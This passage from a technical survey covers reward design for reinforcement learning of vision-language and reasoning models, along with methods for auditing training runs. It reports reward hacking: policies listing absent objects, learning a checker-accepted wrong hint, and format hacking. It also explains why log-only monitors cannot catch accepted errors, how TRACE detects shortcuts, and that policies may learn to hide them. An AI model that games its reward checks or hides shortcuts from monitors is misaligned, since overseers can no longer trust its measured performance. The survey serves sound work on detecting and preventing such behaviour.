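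The model also had to solve the problems often enough for groups of responses to include both right and wrong answers. The team sampled 16 responses to each prompt with the image and 16 without it. Without the image, the 7-billion-parameter starting model was right 0.3% of the time. On 92.9% of the prompts, the image helped and the model was right on some attempts but not all.

The team tested the trained model on new plots with 20 points, more than any in training:

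| Task | In training? | Before | After 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a point from a relation | yes | 42.5% | 87.5% |
| Locate a named point | no | 62.0% | 95.0% |
| Read a marked point | no | 61.0% | 89.0% |

Three controls support the conclusion that the model learned this from the images. Accuracy at finding points fell to zero when gray canvases replaced the test images, so the answers depended on the image. The model gained essentially nothing when gray canvases replaced the training images, even with real images at test time. In four pairs of runs compared after 30 steps, the runs with real images scored an average of 35 points higher.

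The third control kept the real images but added a caption from which the model could read the answer. The model earned nearly the full accuracy reward in training, but when tested with only the image it gained 12.0 points, compared with 32.3 when trained without captions. Including the image in the prompt was not enough when the model could earn the reward more easily by reading the caption.

The training reward was also a poor guide to progress. It passed 0.97 by step 13, while accuracy at finding points on new plots kept rising until step 75. The vision encoder was frozen, so accuracy improved because the language model made better use of the same visual input.

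Training only on plots had a cost. The team mixed them with ordinary image questions from a set called ViRL39K and trained each mixture once for 30 steps:

| Share of plot problems | Change at finding points | Accuracy on ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|
| (before training) | | 50.9% |
| None | −1.0 points | 54.8% |
| One third | +27.5 points | 51.9% |
| All | +33.0 points | 41.9% |

One third was enough for most of the gain and avoided the drop on ordinary questions, but it also lost most of the improvement from ordinary training. All the constructed problems were synthetic plots. Photographs are harder to edit so that exactly one relevant fact changes, and the team leaves them to future work.

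### Paying for correct perception

The other approach is to add a reward for describing the image correctly. In *Perception-R1*, Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2025) first tested whether accuracy and format rewards alone improve perception. They trained two 7-billion-parameter models on Geometry3K. Annotators then read the responses to 50 problems and recorded whether each response misdescribed anything in the image that mattered for the answer. The table shows the counts for the newer model, Qwen2.5-VL.

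| Image description | Final answer | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | 19 | 23 |
| Correct | Wrong | 3 | 1 |
| Wrong | Correct | 11 | 15 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 17 | 11 |

Correct answers rose from 30 to 38, but correct descriptions rose only from 22 to 24. After training, the model misread the image in 15 of the 38 cases it answered correctly.

The team tested whether perception had changed with McNemar's test, which uses only the problems where the verdict on the description changed. Four descriptions became correct and two became wrong (p = 0.69). For the older model, Qwen2-VL, five became correct and one became wrong (p = 0.22). The team concludes that this training fails to improve perception effectively, but the sample is too small to establish that. With six changes, the result would be significant at the usual 5% level only if all six were in the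 same direction, so the test could easily miss a moderate improvement.

Their remedy uses a list of visual facts for each problem, such as "GE = 10". A stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, solved the training problems, and a language model extracted the facts from its correct solutions. During training, a judge model checks which of these facts appear in the response, and the perception reward is the share it finds. A response that states three of four facts earns 0.75, which is multiplied by a weight and added to the accuracy and format rewards. The policy began to repeat itself under this reward, so the team added a repetition penalty.

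With the full method, ten descriptions became correct and two became wrong on the same 50 problems (p = 0.04). Averaging the paper's results on eight benchmarks gives an accuracy of 53.0% for the full method and 50.6% for ordinary GRPO. The repetition penalty alone reached 51.7%, so the perception reward accounts for a little over half the gain.

The result depends on the judge. With a 7-billion-parameter judge instead of the usual 32-billion-parameter one, the perception reward quickly reached its maximum, and the trained model scored lower than the untrained one on two benchmarks. Reversing a random 20% of the larger judge's verdicts did much less harm, and the model still scored higher on average than one trained with ordinary GRPO. This fits the earlier distinction between random errors and errors that a policy can learn to exploit.

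### Separate rewards for seeing and reasoning

Even with a perception reward, a single advantage still updates the whole network. If the vision encoder supplies the right information but the language model makes an arithmetic mistake, the update penalizes both. If the encoder supplies faulty information but the answer is right by luck, the update reinforces both.

Cho, Park and Park (2026), in *Are We Rewarding the Wrong Module?*, propose updating the vision encoder separately from the rest of the model. For each training problem, the model also answers a checklist of simple questions about the image, such as what length is marked on a line. The checklist results update only the vision encoder, while final-answer accuracy updates only the language model and the projector, a small component that connects the encoder to the language model. A checklist attempt counts as good perception if more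 than 70% of its answers are right, and it has a larger effect when the evidence is clearer.

The team trained all methods on Geometry3K and averaged accuracy over seven benchmarks:

| Method | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 33.6% | 40.9% |
| GRPO | 35.2% | 42.0% |
| Perception-R1 reward | 34.8% | 41.3% |
| Checklist and answer rewards, both updating everything | 34.0% | not reported |
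| Checklist for the encoder, answers for the rest | 37.2% | 44.0% |

The same two rewards did worse than GRPO when both updated the whole network, so separating their updates seems to matter more than adding a reward. The Perception-R1 reward also did worse than GRPO in this comparison, although it had beaten GRPO in its own paper. Cho and colleagues trained small adapter modules instead of all the parameters, among other differences, so the reward's benefit may depend on the training setup.

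The separate updates scored about two points higher than GRPO at both sizes. They require a checklist for every problem, which GPT-5.6 Luna wrote, and 12 extra responses to every checklist question. It is also unclear how often the encoder is the main weakness, since Ye and colleagues' model improved so much with its encoder frozen.

### Changing the tasks or the reward

No study has compared the two approaches directly, and their gains come from different tests. Constructed problems come with exact answers, so they need no judge. But a developer must be able to generate them, and skill at finding points in plots may not carry over to reading a medical scan. Perception rewards work with existing problems, but they require lists of visual facts. They also reward the policy for mentioning facts, whether or not it uses them. In the study of multimodal reward hacking described earlier, the vision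 models that earned points for listing image contents had the same incentive.

A sensible first step is Ye and colleagues' measurement, which samples the starting model with and without each image and requires no training. If a question's success rate is 60% with the image and 55% without it, most of its rewards will go to responses that didn't need the image. Replacing such questions takes less work than building a perception judge. A perception reward has a clearer purpose when a problem does need the image and the model keeps misreading it.

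### Overlap as a reward

Tasks that ask where something is make it much harder to succeed without looking, but they raise the question of how close is close enough. The usual measure is *intersection over union* (IoU), the area that the predicted and reference boxes share divided by the total area they cover. For two squares 100 pixels wide, with one shifted sideways by d pixels, it is

IoU = (100 − d) / (100 + d)

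A shift of 33 pixels gives an IoU of 0.50, 34 pixels gives 0.49, and 90 pixels gives 0.05. With a threshold of 0.5, the first box gets a reward of 1 and the other two get 0. The table compares this all-or-nothing reward with one equal to the IoU, for an invented group of four responses.

| IoU | Threshold reward | Advantage | Graded reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 1 | +1 | 0.90 | +1.37 |
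| 0.51 | 1 | +1 | 0.51 | +0.07 |
| 0.49 | 0 | −1 | 0.49 | +0.01 |
| 0.05 | 0 | −1 | 0.05 | −1.45 |

The graded reward treats the two middle boxes almost alike and separates the good box from the mediocre one. It also gives a signal when every box misses the threshold. If two boxes score 0.49 and two score 0.05, the graded advantages are +1 and −1, while the threshold reward gives all four an advantage of zero. Late in training, however, the same rescaling also gives boxes at 0.90 and 0.92 advantages of −1 and +1, even if the reference box is not accurate enough to justify the distinction.

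*VLM-R1* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used the IoU itself as the accuracy reward for locating a single object from a description. On a test with indirect descriptions, such as those that require recognizing a goalkeeper, this training raised a 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 56.5% to 63.1%, while training by imitation on the same data lowered it to 54.8%. The team did not try a threshold reward on this task.

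### Several objects and an exploited score

When an image contains several objects, the reward must also account for missed and invented ones. *Visual-RFT* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) matches each predicted box to a reference box, counts matches below a minimum IoU as zero, and averages over the predicted boxes. The model outputs a confidence c for each box, and the confidence reward is c if the box matches an object and 1 − c if it doesn't. The total also includes a format reward. An extension, *Visual-RFT++* (2026), keeps these three parts.

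With two training images for each of eight object categories, this reward raised a 2-billion-parameter model's mean average precision (mAP) from 19.6 to 41.5, while imitation raised it only to 21.0. mAP is the standard detection score and accounts for both false boxes and missed objects. The gain is large for so little data, but the experiment compared two training methods, so it doesn't show whether graded rewards work better than all-or-nothing ones.

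The formula averages over the boxes the model reports, so the model can raise its reward by leaving out a difficult object. Three boxes with IoUs of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.65 average 0.75, while reporting only the first earns 0.9. The confidence reward also encourages overconfidence. If a box has a 70% chance of matching, reporting a confidence of 0.7 earns 0.58 on average, while reporting 1 earns 0.70. The Brier score from the preceding section would avoid this.

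Shen and colleagues first used mAP as the reward for detecting several kinds of objects. The model learned to list far too many objects, and its responses grew much longer. The standard scoring code ignores any category that does not appear in the image, and the researchers had deliberately included some absent categories in the training prompts. Boxes for absent objects therefore did not lower the reward, so the safest strategy was to report every object named in the prompt.

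The team stopped this by multiplying the score by

min(1, number of real objects / number of predicted boxes)

Suppose an image contains two of the requested objects, and a response boxes both perfectly but adds six boxes for absent ones. The original reward is still 1, while the penalty lowers it to 2/8 = 0.25. The table shows the results on COCO, a standard collection of labeled photographs. The final test asked for all 80 categories, so it revealed when models boxed objects that weren't there.

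| Training reward | mAP | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| (before training) | 14.2 | 56.1% | 33.8% |
| Average precision at an IoU threshold of 0.5 | 11.4 | 45.3% | 31.9% |
| mAP, averaged over several thresholds | 11.8 | 46.0% | 33.3% |
| mAP with the penalty for extra boxes | 21.1 | 67.3% | 43.8% |

Without the penalty to close the loophole, both rewards left the model worse than before training, and averaging over several thresholds instead of using one made almost no difference. The team warns that the penalty can make a model too cautious and lower its recall, the share of real objects it finds, but recall rose at all three model sizes they tested.

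### Clicks on a screen

Models that operate software have to click on the right button or icon. A click anywhere inside the target works, so an all-or-nothing reward matches the real goal exactly, but it gives no signal when every attempt misses. Tang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *GUI-G²*, use a reward that falls smoothly with distance from the target's center:

R = exp(−½ [(dx/σx)² + (dy/σy)²])

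Here dx and dy are the horizontal and vertical distances from the center, and σx and σy are half the target's width and height. A second term rewards a predicted box of the right size and position. The next table applies the distance formula to a button 100 pixels wide and 40 high.

| Click, relative to the center | Hits the button? | All-or-nothing reward | Distance reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the center | yes | 1 | 1.00 |
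| 49 pixels right, 19 up | yes | 1 | 0.39 |
| 55 pixels right | no | 0 | 0.55 |
| 150 pixels right | no | 0 | 0.01 |

The near miss scores higher than the hit in the corner. This may do little harm, because both rewards are highest when the policy aims for the center. *GUI-C²* (2026) avoids the problem by giving 0.6 for a hit and up to 0.4 for closeness, so a hit always scores higher than a miss on this part of the reward.

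Tang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model with several rewards and tested it on ScreenSpot-v2, a set of screenshots with instructions:

| Training reward | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| (before training) | 88.8% |
| 1 for a hit | 87.4% |
| 1 for an IoU above 0.5 | 85.8% |
| Distance reward inside the target only | 88.4% |
| Distance reward with a fixed σ for all targets | 87.8% |
| Full distance reward, scaled to the target | 93.3% |

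Credit for near misses clearly helped only when its range matched the target's size. With the same range for every target, the graded reward was barely better than the all-or-nothing one. Surprisingly, both all-or-nothing rewards left the model below its starting accuracy, so a better-tuned all-or-nothing reward might narrow the gap.

The same study compares results with and without compulsory reasoning, a comparison that was missing for image tasks. The model scored 88.7% when think tags were required. Without them, it scored 93.3% and used an eighth of the tokens.

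Graded rewards are riskier when the reference positions are unreliable. In *Learning from Reliable Negatives* (2026), the model trains on positions estimated without human labels. After 50 steps, accuracy on ScreenSpot-v2 was 87.6% with an all-or-nothing reward and 87.7% with a distance reward. By step 159, it had risen to 88.9% with the all-or-nothing reward and fallen to 85.2% with the distance reward. A reward based on IoU ended at 87.7%. If an estimated position is 20 pixels off, a distance reward keeps pulling the policy toward the wrong spot, while an all-or-nothing reward gives full credit for any click in the accepted area.

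A published reward formula can also differ from the released code, which matters to anyone reusing it. *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the paper for SE-GUI, another model trained with a distance-based reward, defines the closeness term as (1 − d/D)², where d is the distance from the center and D is the largest possible distance. The released code uses 1 − (d/D)². For a click halfway to the farthest corner, the first formula gives 0.25 and the second gives 0.75. The second also barely changes near the target, where small differences in distance decide whether a click hits.

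### Segments of a video

Zero overlap is especially common when a model must find when something happens in a long video, because the event may last only seconds. Suppose the target runs from 100 to 110 seconds. Predictions of 112–122 and 500–510 seconds both have an IoU of zero, though the first begins only two seconds after the target ends.

*TAR* (2025) and *MUSEG* (2025) change the overlap formula to distinguish such misses. *TAR* lets the numerator go below zero, so it is −2 for the first prediction and −390 for the second. *MUSEG* pairs predicted segments with reference segments and uses a version of IoU that also depends on the gap between the paired segments. This pairing is a problem when a model splits one event into two segments, because only one of them can match.

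Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *TimeLens2*, avoid pairing by measuring how far the predicted time would have to move to cover the target. They use the Wasserstein distance W, which for two segments of equal length is simply the shift between them. The reward is the IoU plus

exp(−W / length of the target)

minus 1 if the output is unreadable. The first prediction is 12 seconds off and earns exp(−1.2) = 0.30. The second is 400 seconds off and earns practically nothing. In groups where every response had zero overlap, the new term gave a usable ranking 75.8% of the time. The complete method improved models of three sizes by 13.0 to 18.1 points of average IoU, but that includes a large new set of training videos.

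Rewards based on overlap can also give too much credit. *Time-R1* (2025) subtracts credit for errors in the start and end times, which lowers the reward in one example from 0.5 to 0.28.

*Temporal-Aware Reasoning Optimization for Video Temporal Grounding* (2026) adds a reward for reasoning that depends on what the video shows. The method shuffles the frames around the start and end of the event and measures how much less probable the model's reasoning becomes. A large drop means that the reasoning relied on the order of those frames, since shuffling would hardly affect reasoning that could fit any video. The model earns this bonus only if its predicted segment overlaps the target by more than a set amount.

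## Judging what a training run has taught

The average training reward is the easiest sign of progress to record. It can rise because the policy solves more problems, because it makes more of the mistakes that the checker accepts, or because it puts more of its answers in the place the checker parses. The reward curve looks the same in each case. To tell these causes apart, a developer needs information from outside the run, such as audited answers, comparison runs with weaker rewards, or new tests.

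### When accepted errors crowd out correct answers

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, analyze a checker that accepts every correct response and some wrong ones. Let p be the share of responses that it accepts and q the share of accepted responses that are wrong. The average reward is p, but the policy's true accuracy is p(1 − q). Suppose training raises p from 70% to 90% and q from 20% to 40%. The reward rises by 20 points while accuracy falls from 56% to 54%. At any moment, accuracy is falling if

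p × (growth rate of q) > (1 − q) × (growth rate of p)

The left side is the accuracy lost as errors make up a larger share of the accepted responses, and the right side is the accuracy gained from higher acceptance.

Correct responses and accepted errors earn the same reward, so whether q grows depends on how the model's parameters connect them. Let s_G, s_H and s_N be the directions in which a small parameter change most quickly raises the log-probability of correct responses, accepted errors and rejected responses. For exact updates with very small steps, the team proved that q grows when

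(s_H − s_G)·(s_G − s_N) + q‖s_H − s_G‖² > 0

The first term is positive if changes that favor correct responses over rejected ones favor accepted errors even more. In programming, for example, learning to write code that runs might favor programs with hard-coded outputs over real solutions. The second term is never negative, and it increases with q if the directions stay the same, because accepted errors then supply more of the update. Accepted errors can therefore speed up their own growth, although the directions change during training and the growth may stop.

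In simulations with a simple policy, the change in accuracy also depended on what share of accepted responses were wrong at the start. When 10% were wrong, accuracy rose throughout. When 30% were wrong, it rose and then fell, and when half were wrong, it fell from the beginning. The reward rose in all three cases.

### Why the training log cannot reveal the errors

Moya and colleagues proved that no method can guarantee finding, from a run's log alone, the wrong responses that the checker accepted. Two versions of a task could have the same checker, with every accepted response correct in one version and some wrong in the other. If both runs start from the same model and use the same random choices, they sample the same responses, receive the same rewards and make the same updates, so their logs are identical, even if they include every probability and gradient. A monitor that reads only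 the log must raise an alarm in both cases or in neither, so it is wrong in one of them.

For the same reason, no fix based on the log is guaranteed to work. If the accepted responses that are correct in one version are wrong in the other, and vice versa, an update that suppresses errors in one version suppresses correct answers in the other. A KL penalty has the same limitation, because it depends on the policy and not on whether responses are correct.

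The theorem still allows some monitors to work. Someone who reads the responses and knows what the task requires can tell which version is real. A monitor can also work if it relies on a sound assumption about how errors differ from solutions.

### A run that learned to copy a wrong answer

The team then trained a half-billion-parameter model to convert six digits into twelve by replacing each digit with a pair from a table. The checker compared only the last two digits with the correct answer. Every prompt included a hint with a wrong beginning and the right final pair, so copying the hint earned the full reward. Before reinforcement learning, the model imitated a mix of correct solutions (30%), copied hints (30%) and answers that the checker would reject (40%).

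GRPO then ran for 20 rounds with 16 responses each. Acceptance on test problems rose from 69.5% to 99.4%, while correctness fell from 30.5% to 2.2%. Acceptance also rose and correctness also fell in all five repeated runs. A developer who saw only the reward would have thought the model had nearly mastered the task.

To correct this, the team gave the training program the true correctness labels for some accepted responses. The program used the errors among them to estimate the part of the update that made accepted errors more probable, then subtracted it. If only a quarter of accepted responses were checked, the program counted each error four times to account for errors in the rest.

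Subtracting this direction can also suppress correct responses, because they share parameters with the errors. A *projected* version of the correction removes the part that would change the overall acceptance rate. If acceptance keeps rising as before and accepted errors become rarer, correct responses must become more common. The table shows results for both versions, averaged over five runs.

| Training | Share of accepted responses audited | Accepted | Correct |
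|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 69.5% | 30.5% |
| GRPO | none | 99.4% | 2.2% |
| GRPO with simple correction | all | 99.7% | 98.4% |
| GRPO with projected correction | all | 98.9% | 97.2% |
| GRPO with simple correction | half | 99.1% | 97.2% |
| GRPO with projected correction | half | 99.1% | 93.9% |
| GRPO with simple correction | a quarter | 99.5% | 96.1% |
| GRPO with projected correction | a quarter | 99.5% | 95.2% |

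The runs with and without the correction all end with a reward near 1. The projection made learning faster but did not improve the final result. When every accepted response was audited, 85.0% of responses to a separate set of problems were correct after five rounds with the projection, and 65.6% without it. The simple correction, which works much like taking back the reward for errors that the audit finds, is therefore a reasonable first choice.

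Auditing a quarter of accepted responses took an average of 72 labels per run. This is encouraging, but each run generated only 320 responses, so it is weak evidence of how many labels a run with millions of responses would need. The audits were also always correct, and the model had learned to copy the hint before GRPO began. In a real task, the audit would have to detect errors that had not been planted in advance.

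### How much of a gain is formatting

Part of a real gain in measured accuracy may come from learning the answer format. To estimate how much, Xin, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length*, trained models on 17,000 mathematics problems with either an accuracy reward or a format reward. The format reward went to solutions with the standard layout, whether or not the answer was right. Algebra software checked that the mathematics was well formed.

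For about the first 15 steps, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math model improved as much with the format reward as with the accuracy reward. That early phase accounted for about 85% of the total improvement. The format-only run then barely improved further, even after 100 steps. The next table shows the average score on three mathematics benchmarks for six models, with the last column calculated from the other three columns.

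| Starting model | Before | Accuracy reward | Format reward only | Share of the gain from format alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B | 27.1% | 43.1% | 41.0% | 87% |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 36.6% | 53.0% | 51.6% | 91% |
| Qwen2.5-Math 72B | 56.2% | 64.5% | 62.6% | 77% |
| DeepSeek-Math 7B | 0.3% | 13.1% | 13.2% | 101% |
| Llama-3.1 8B, with further mathematics training | 18.7% | 38.7% | 30.4% | 59% |
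| Mathstral 7B, from Mistral | 23.6% | 32.9% | 27.7% | 44% |

The share of the improvement that comes from the format reward varies so much that a result from one model family is a poor guide to another. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, the format reward raised the Mistral model's score by 0.6 points, while the accuracy reward raised it by 10.4.

These shares also depend on how well the accuracy run went. Other researchers used an accuracy reward to train Oat-Zero-7B from the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, and it scored 60.0% in the team's evaluation. The format reward achieved 64% of Oat-Zero-7B's gain, compared with 91% of the gain from the team's own accuracy run.

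The team also tried a reward for format and moderate length, which was highest for responses of half the permitted length. This raised the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's score to 56.8%, compared with 53.0% for the accuracy reward. The paper reports that models trained this way reach 92–107% of the accuracy-trained models' scores, but those scores include what the models could do before training. The Llama model reached 92% of its accuracy-trained counterpart's final score but only 85% of its gain.

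Xin and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly activates knowledge from pretraining. The results support this for the early gains, but they show that a strict benchmark can greatly underestimate the starting model. The DeepSeek model's score rose from almost zero to 13% when it learned a layout, so it must already have known more mathematics than its first score indicated.

### A score of zero caused by the wrong layout

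An answer format learned in training can also hide a model's ability. In *RLAR*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on a mixture of mathematics, programming, translation and conversation. The GSM8K instructions required four hash signs before the final answer, while the MATH instructions required the answer in a box. With each of three learned reward models, the policy's GSM8K score fell from 32.0% to exactly 0, but its MATH score rose from 19.8% to between 35.8% and 72.6%.

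The team read the responses and found that the policies had started to use the box for both benchmarks. The zero therefore reflected a failure to follow the GSM8K instructions, not a loss of arithmetic ability. Feng and colleagues call this "format hacking", but the reward models may have scored both layouts alike, in which case the policies could have learned to use one for everything without exploiting a preference for it.

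The same starting model reached 95.3% on GSM8K when trained with rewards that people chose for each task, including an exact numerical check for mathematics. It reached 93.7% with RLAR, the team's own method, which uses a language model to choose or write a suitable reward function for each prompt. Much of this apparent gain of more than 60 points may also come from formatting, since Shi and colleagues measured over 93% on GSM8K for an untrained Qwen3 model half the size. People read the responses when a score is exactly zero, but they could easily mistake a drop from 90% to 75% caused by formatting for a loss of ability.

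### Gains from random rewards

Some models improve even when their rewards are random. According to *Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025), Rulin Shao and colleagues reported large gains from random rewards on MATH-500 for Qwen2.5-Math models, but not for several other model families. Random rewards give correct and wrong responses the same average advantage of zero, so they cannot have taught the model which answers were right.

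Rulin Shao's team suspected clipping, GRPO's limit on the size of an update. With a limit of 20%, one update can raise a token's probability from 0.5 to 0.6, but only from 0.01 to 0.012. Clipping could therefore favor what the model already tends to write, which helps if its usual approach is sound.

Chen and colleagues tested this by removing clipping. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model often improved without it and sometimes got worse with it. Clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens, and they calculated that its contribution to the update was at most about a seventeenth of the unclipped part. That calculation is weaker evidence than the experiment, because a small but consistent bias can add up over many updates, while random changes largely cancel out.

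Another explanation is contamination, meaning that the models saw the test problems during pretraining. Wu and colleagues found signs of this for Qwen2.5-Math on MATH-500 and suggested that random rewards bring out memorized solutions. In 2026, Yan and colleagues also attributed the gains to contamination.

Contamination alone does not explain the gains, since Chen and colleagues found that a weaker Qwen2.5-Math model did not improve as much, although it may have seen the same problems. A Llama model that had been trained on a stronger model's reasoning did improve, from 65.6% to 76.6% in 100 steps without clipping. The run then became unstable and accuracy dropped sharply. This improvement doesn't rule out contamination, because both the original Llama model and its teacher showed signs of having seen MATH-500.

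Chen and colleagues instead emphasize the model's strength. They calculate that if c of G responses are correct, random rewards reduce the correct responses' total advantage, before division by the standard deviation, by an average of c(G − c)/G. For a group of 16, this loss is 4 when half the responses are correct and 1.75 when 14 are, so a strong model has less to lose. However, the loss is also 1.75 when only two are correct, and it always equals the whole advantage that accurate rewards would have given. The formula can explain why random rewards do little harm to a strong model, but not why they would improve it.

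In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) applied reinforcement learning to published checkpoints from successive points in the training of OLMo-2, a 7-billion-parameter model. They used newly generated arithmetic word problems, so the model could not have memorized the answers. For a checkpoint from early in pretraining, accurate and random rewards both raised accuracy by about half a point. For one from the end of pretraining, accurate rewards raised accuracy by 79.5 points and random rewards by 4.3. For one from shortly after the start of a later stage with more task-focused data, random rewards raised accuracy by an average of 26.8 points.

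The eight runs behind that average were very uneven. Four rose from 13.5% to between 59.0% and 77.5%. Across the twelve checkpoints from the later stage, the average effect of random rewards ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to the gain of 26.8, and the gain exceeded 10 points at only three. Several of the paper's graphs highlight the best run, but a developer who trains once should expect a result closer to the average.

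To test the model-strength explanation, the team trained two neighboring checkpoints on the same responses with the same random rewards. The later checkpoint improved more regardless of which one had written the responses, gaining 4.5 points to the earlier one's 0.6 in one case and 13.7 to 2.9 in the other. The number of wrong responses that happened to be rewarded was the same for both, so it cannot explain the difference, and something about the model being trained also matters.

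In another test, the questions were meaningless strings of random tokens. One set of prompts kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem, show the reasoning and put the answer on a marked line. With these prompts, accuracy on real problems rose from 20.5% to 68.5% in the best of 32 runs. Without the instruction, accuracy stayed between 14.5% and 23%. The questions contained no mathematics to learn, so some runs probably happened to reinforce the habit of reasoning step by step and finishing in the requested form. Mao and colleagues acknowledge that the models may only have learned to produce correct responses more reliably, and suggest measuring pass@k to find out.

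Clipping is the least convincing of the three explanations. Contamination may contribute to the gains on MATH-500. It cannot account for gains on new problems, though the later training data may have made that style of problem familiar. Oertell and colleagues doubt that there is a consistent effect to explain. They attribute the reported gains to details of the algorithm and the evaluation, and in their experiments random rewards sometimes made reasoning worse. Mao and colleagues' results varied widely between runs, so studies with only a few runs could reach opposite conclusions.

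### Looking for too little reasoning

If errors that the checker accepted can't be identified from the log alone, detecting them requires an assumption about how they arise. Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025) assume in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* that exploiting a loophole takes less reasoning than solving the problem. Their method, TRACE, cuts off a response's written reasoning at several points, makes the model answer immediately and records how often the checker accepts the answer. The score is the area under the curve of acceptance rate against the amount of reasoning kept.

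Suppose a policy copies a leaked answer, and its answers are accepted 80% of the time with none of its reasoning and 100% of the time at every later cut. With cuts at each quarter of the text, its score is 0.98. A policy that needs its reasoning might have its answers accepted 0%, 0%, 10%, 30% and 100% of the time at the same cuts, for a score of 0.23. TRACE flags a response if its score is above the model's average before training.

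The team planted loopholes in mathematics and programming tasks. In one, the prompt presented the correct answer as the problem's ID number. In another, the checker accepted any negative number, and the policy learned to put a minus sign in front of its final answer without changing its reasoning. A language model used to check these responses for signs of cheating did not flag them.

The team measured detection with the F1 score, which is 1 only if a detector catches every case without false alarms. For a 3-billion-parameter model trained with the leaked ID numbers, TRACE scored close to 1, while a 72-billion-parameter reader model leveled off near 0.7. On programming tasks, TRACE scored about 0.6 and a 32-billion-parameter reader less than 0.1. TRACE also helped to find a loophole. When the team sorted responses into two groups by TRACE score and had a language model compare the groups,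 the model identified the leaked ID numbers.

TRACE is practical because it can be used without knowing which answers are truly correct, but its assumption can lead to both false alarms and missed errors. A policy that has become good at a problem may reach the answer early and keep writing, or it may guess before reasoning on a multiple-choice question, and either can raise its score without any cheating. TRACE would probably miss errors that take as much work as a correct solution, such as a count that is off by one but within the checker's tolerance. It cannot assess responses with no written reasoning, and it becomes less sensitive if the starting model already exploits the loophole.

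Wang and colleagues expect that using the score as a training penalty would teach the policy to hide its shortcuts better. They also found that when a leaked hint required some calculation, the model wrote the calculation out where a reader could see it. TRACE and a reader model can therefore catch different kinds of cheating. TRACE is best used to choose suspicious responses for a person to examine, since the published tests involve simple loopholes that the researchers planted.

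### A procedure for judging a run

1. **Score deliberately bad responses before training.** The bad responses used to test the answer checker should also go through the complete reward, along with a stock opening phrase with nothing after it, a well-formed wrong answer, a correct answer in the wrong layout, and a program that tries to change its own tests. No bad response should score higher than a good one. Gupta and Joshi describe a run in which 94% of outputs turned into the phrase "Thought Process:", which the judge model accepted. In another project, 5 of 10 runs collapsed, mostly into empty outputs. Both failures would show up in this test.

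2. **Log accuracy and format separately.** At each checkpoint, the developer should score the same held-out problems once with the required layout and once with any readable layout. If only the first score rises, the policy is learning where to put its answers.

3. **Run format-only and random-reward baselines.** These runs need the same starting model, prompts, number of steps and sampling settings as the main run. Suppose accuracy rises from 40% to 60% in the main run, to 54% with format alone and to 43% with random rewards. The accuracy reward then added about 6 points beyond what the format reward could achieve. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, used a random-reward baseline for a model that reasons in Greek. The share of responses without the requested answer line fell from 24% to 2.5% with the real reward and stayed flat with the random one,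 so the real reward caused the improvement. Vision models also need a baseline trained on gray images.

4. **Audit accepted answers throughout training.** The sample should be random, and the auditor must know something that the checker does not, such as the full solution or additional tests. With 100 audited responses per checkpoint, a rise in the error share from 5% to 20% would be clear, but a rise from 5% to 8% could be chance. Responses with high TRACE scores can form a second sample, but they would bias the estimated error share if mixed with the first. A panel of language models is a poor substitute for a reliable auditor. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, nine leading judge models made such similar errors that they were worth only about two independent votes.

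5. **Use new benchmarks and several model families.** At least one test should be newer than the starting model's training data or consist of freshly generated problems. Tests from other subjects can also give surprising results. On four science and programming benchmarks, Xin and colleagues' format-only model averaged 42.7%, ahead of the accuracy-trained model at 37.8% and the starting model at 36.2%. A claim about a reward should hold for at least one model outside the Qwen family, where format-only and random-reward gains have been unusually large.

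6. **Repeat the runs and report how much they vary.** Kirouane and Petrocheilos fine-tuned one model three times by imitation, changing only the random seed, and got scores of 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4%. With that much variation, they calculate that reliably detecting a difference of 6.3 points would take about 11 runs of each version, and a difference of 3.2 points about 40. Reinforcement learning may vary more or less than this, so each project has to measure its own spread. A report should give the result of every run, the rule for choosing the final checkpoint, both format scores for the starting and trained models, the baseline results, and the size and error rate of the audit. It should also list any targets the developer set before training, including those the model missed. Kirouane and Petrocheilos did this for a model that often ignored requests to reason in English. Training improved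 its compliance by 9.1 points, which fell short of their target.
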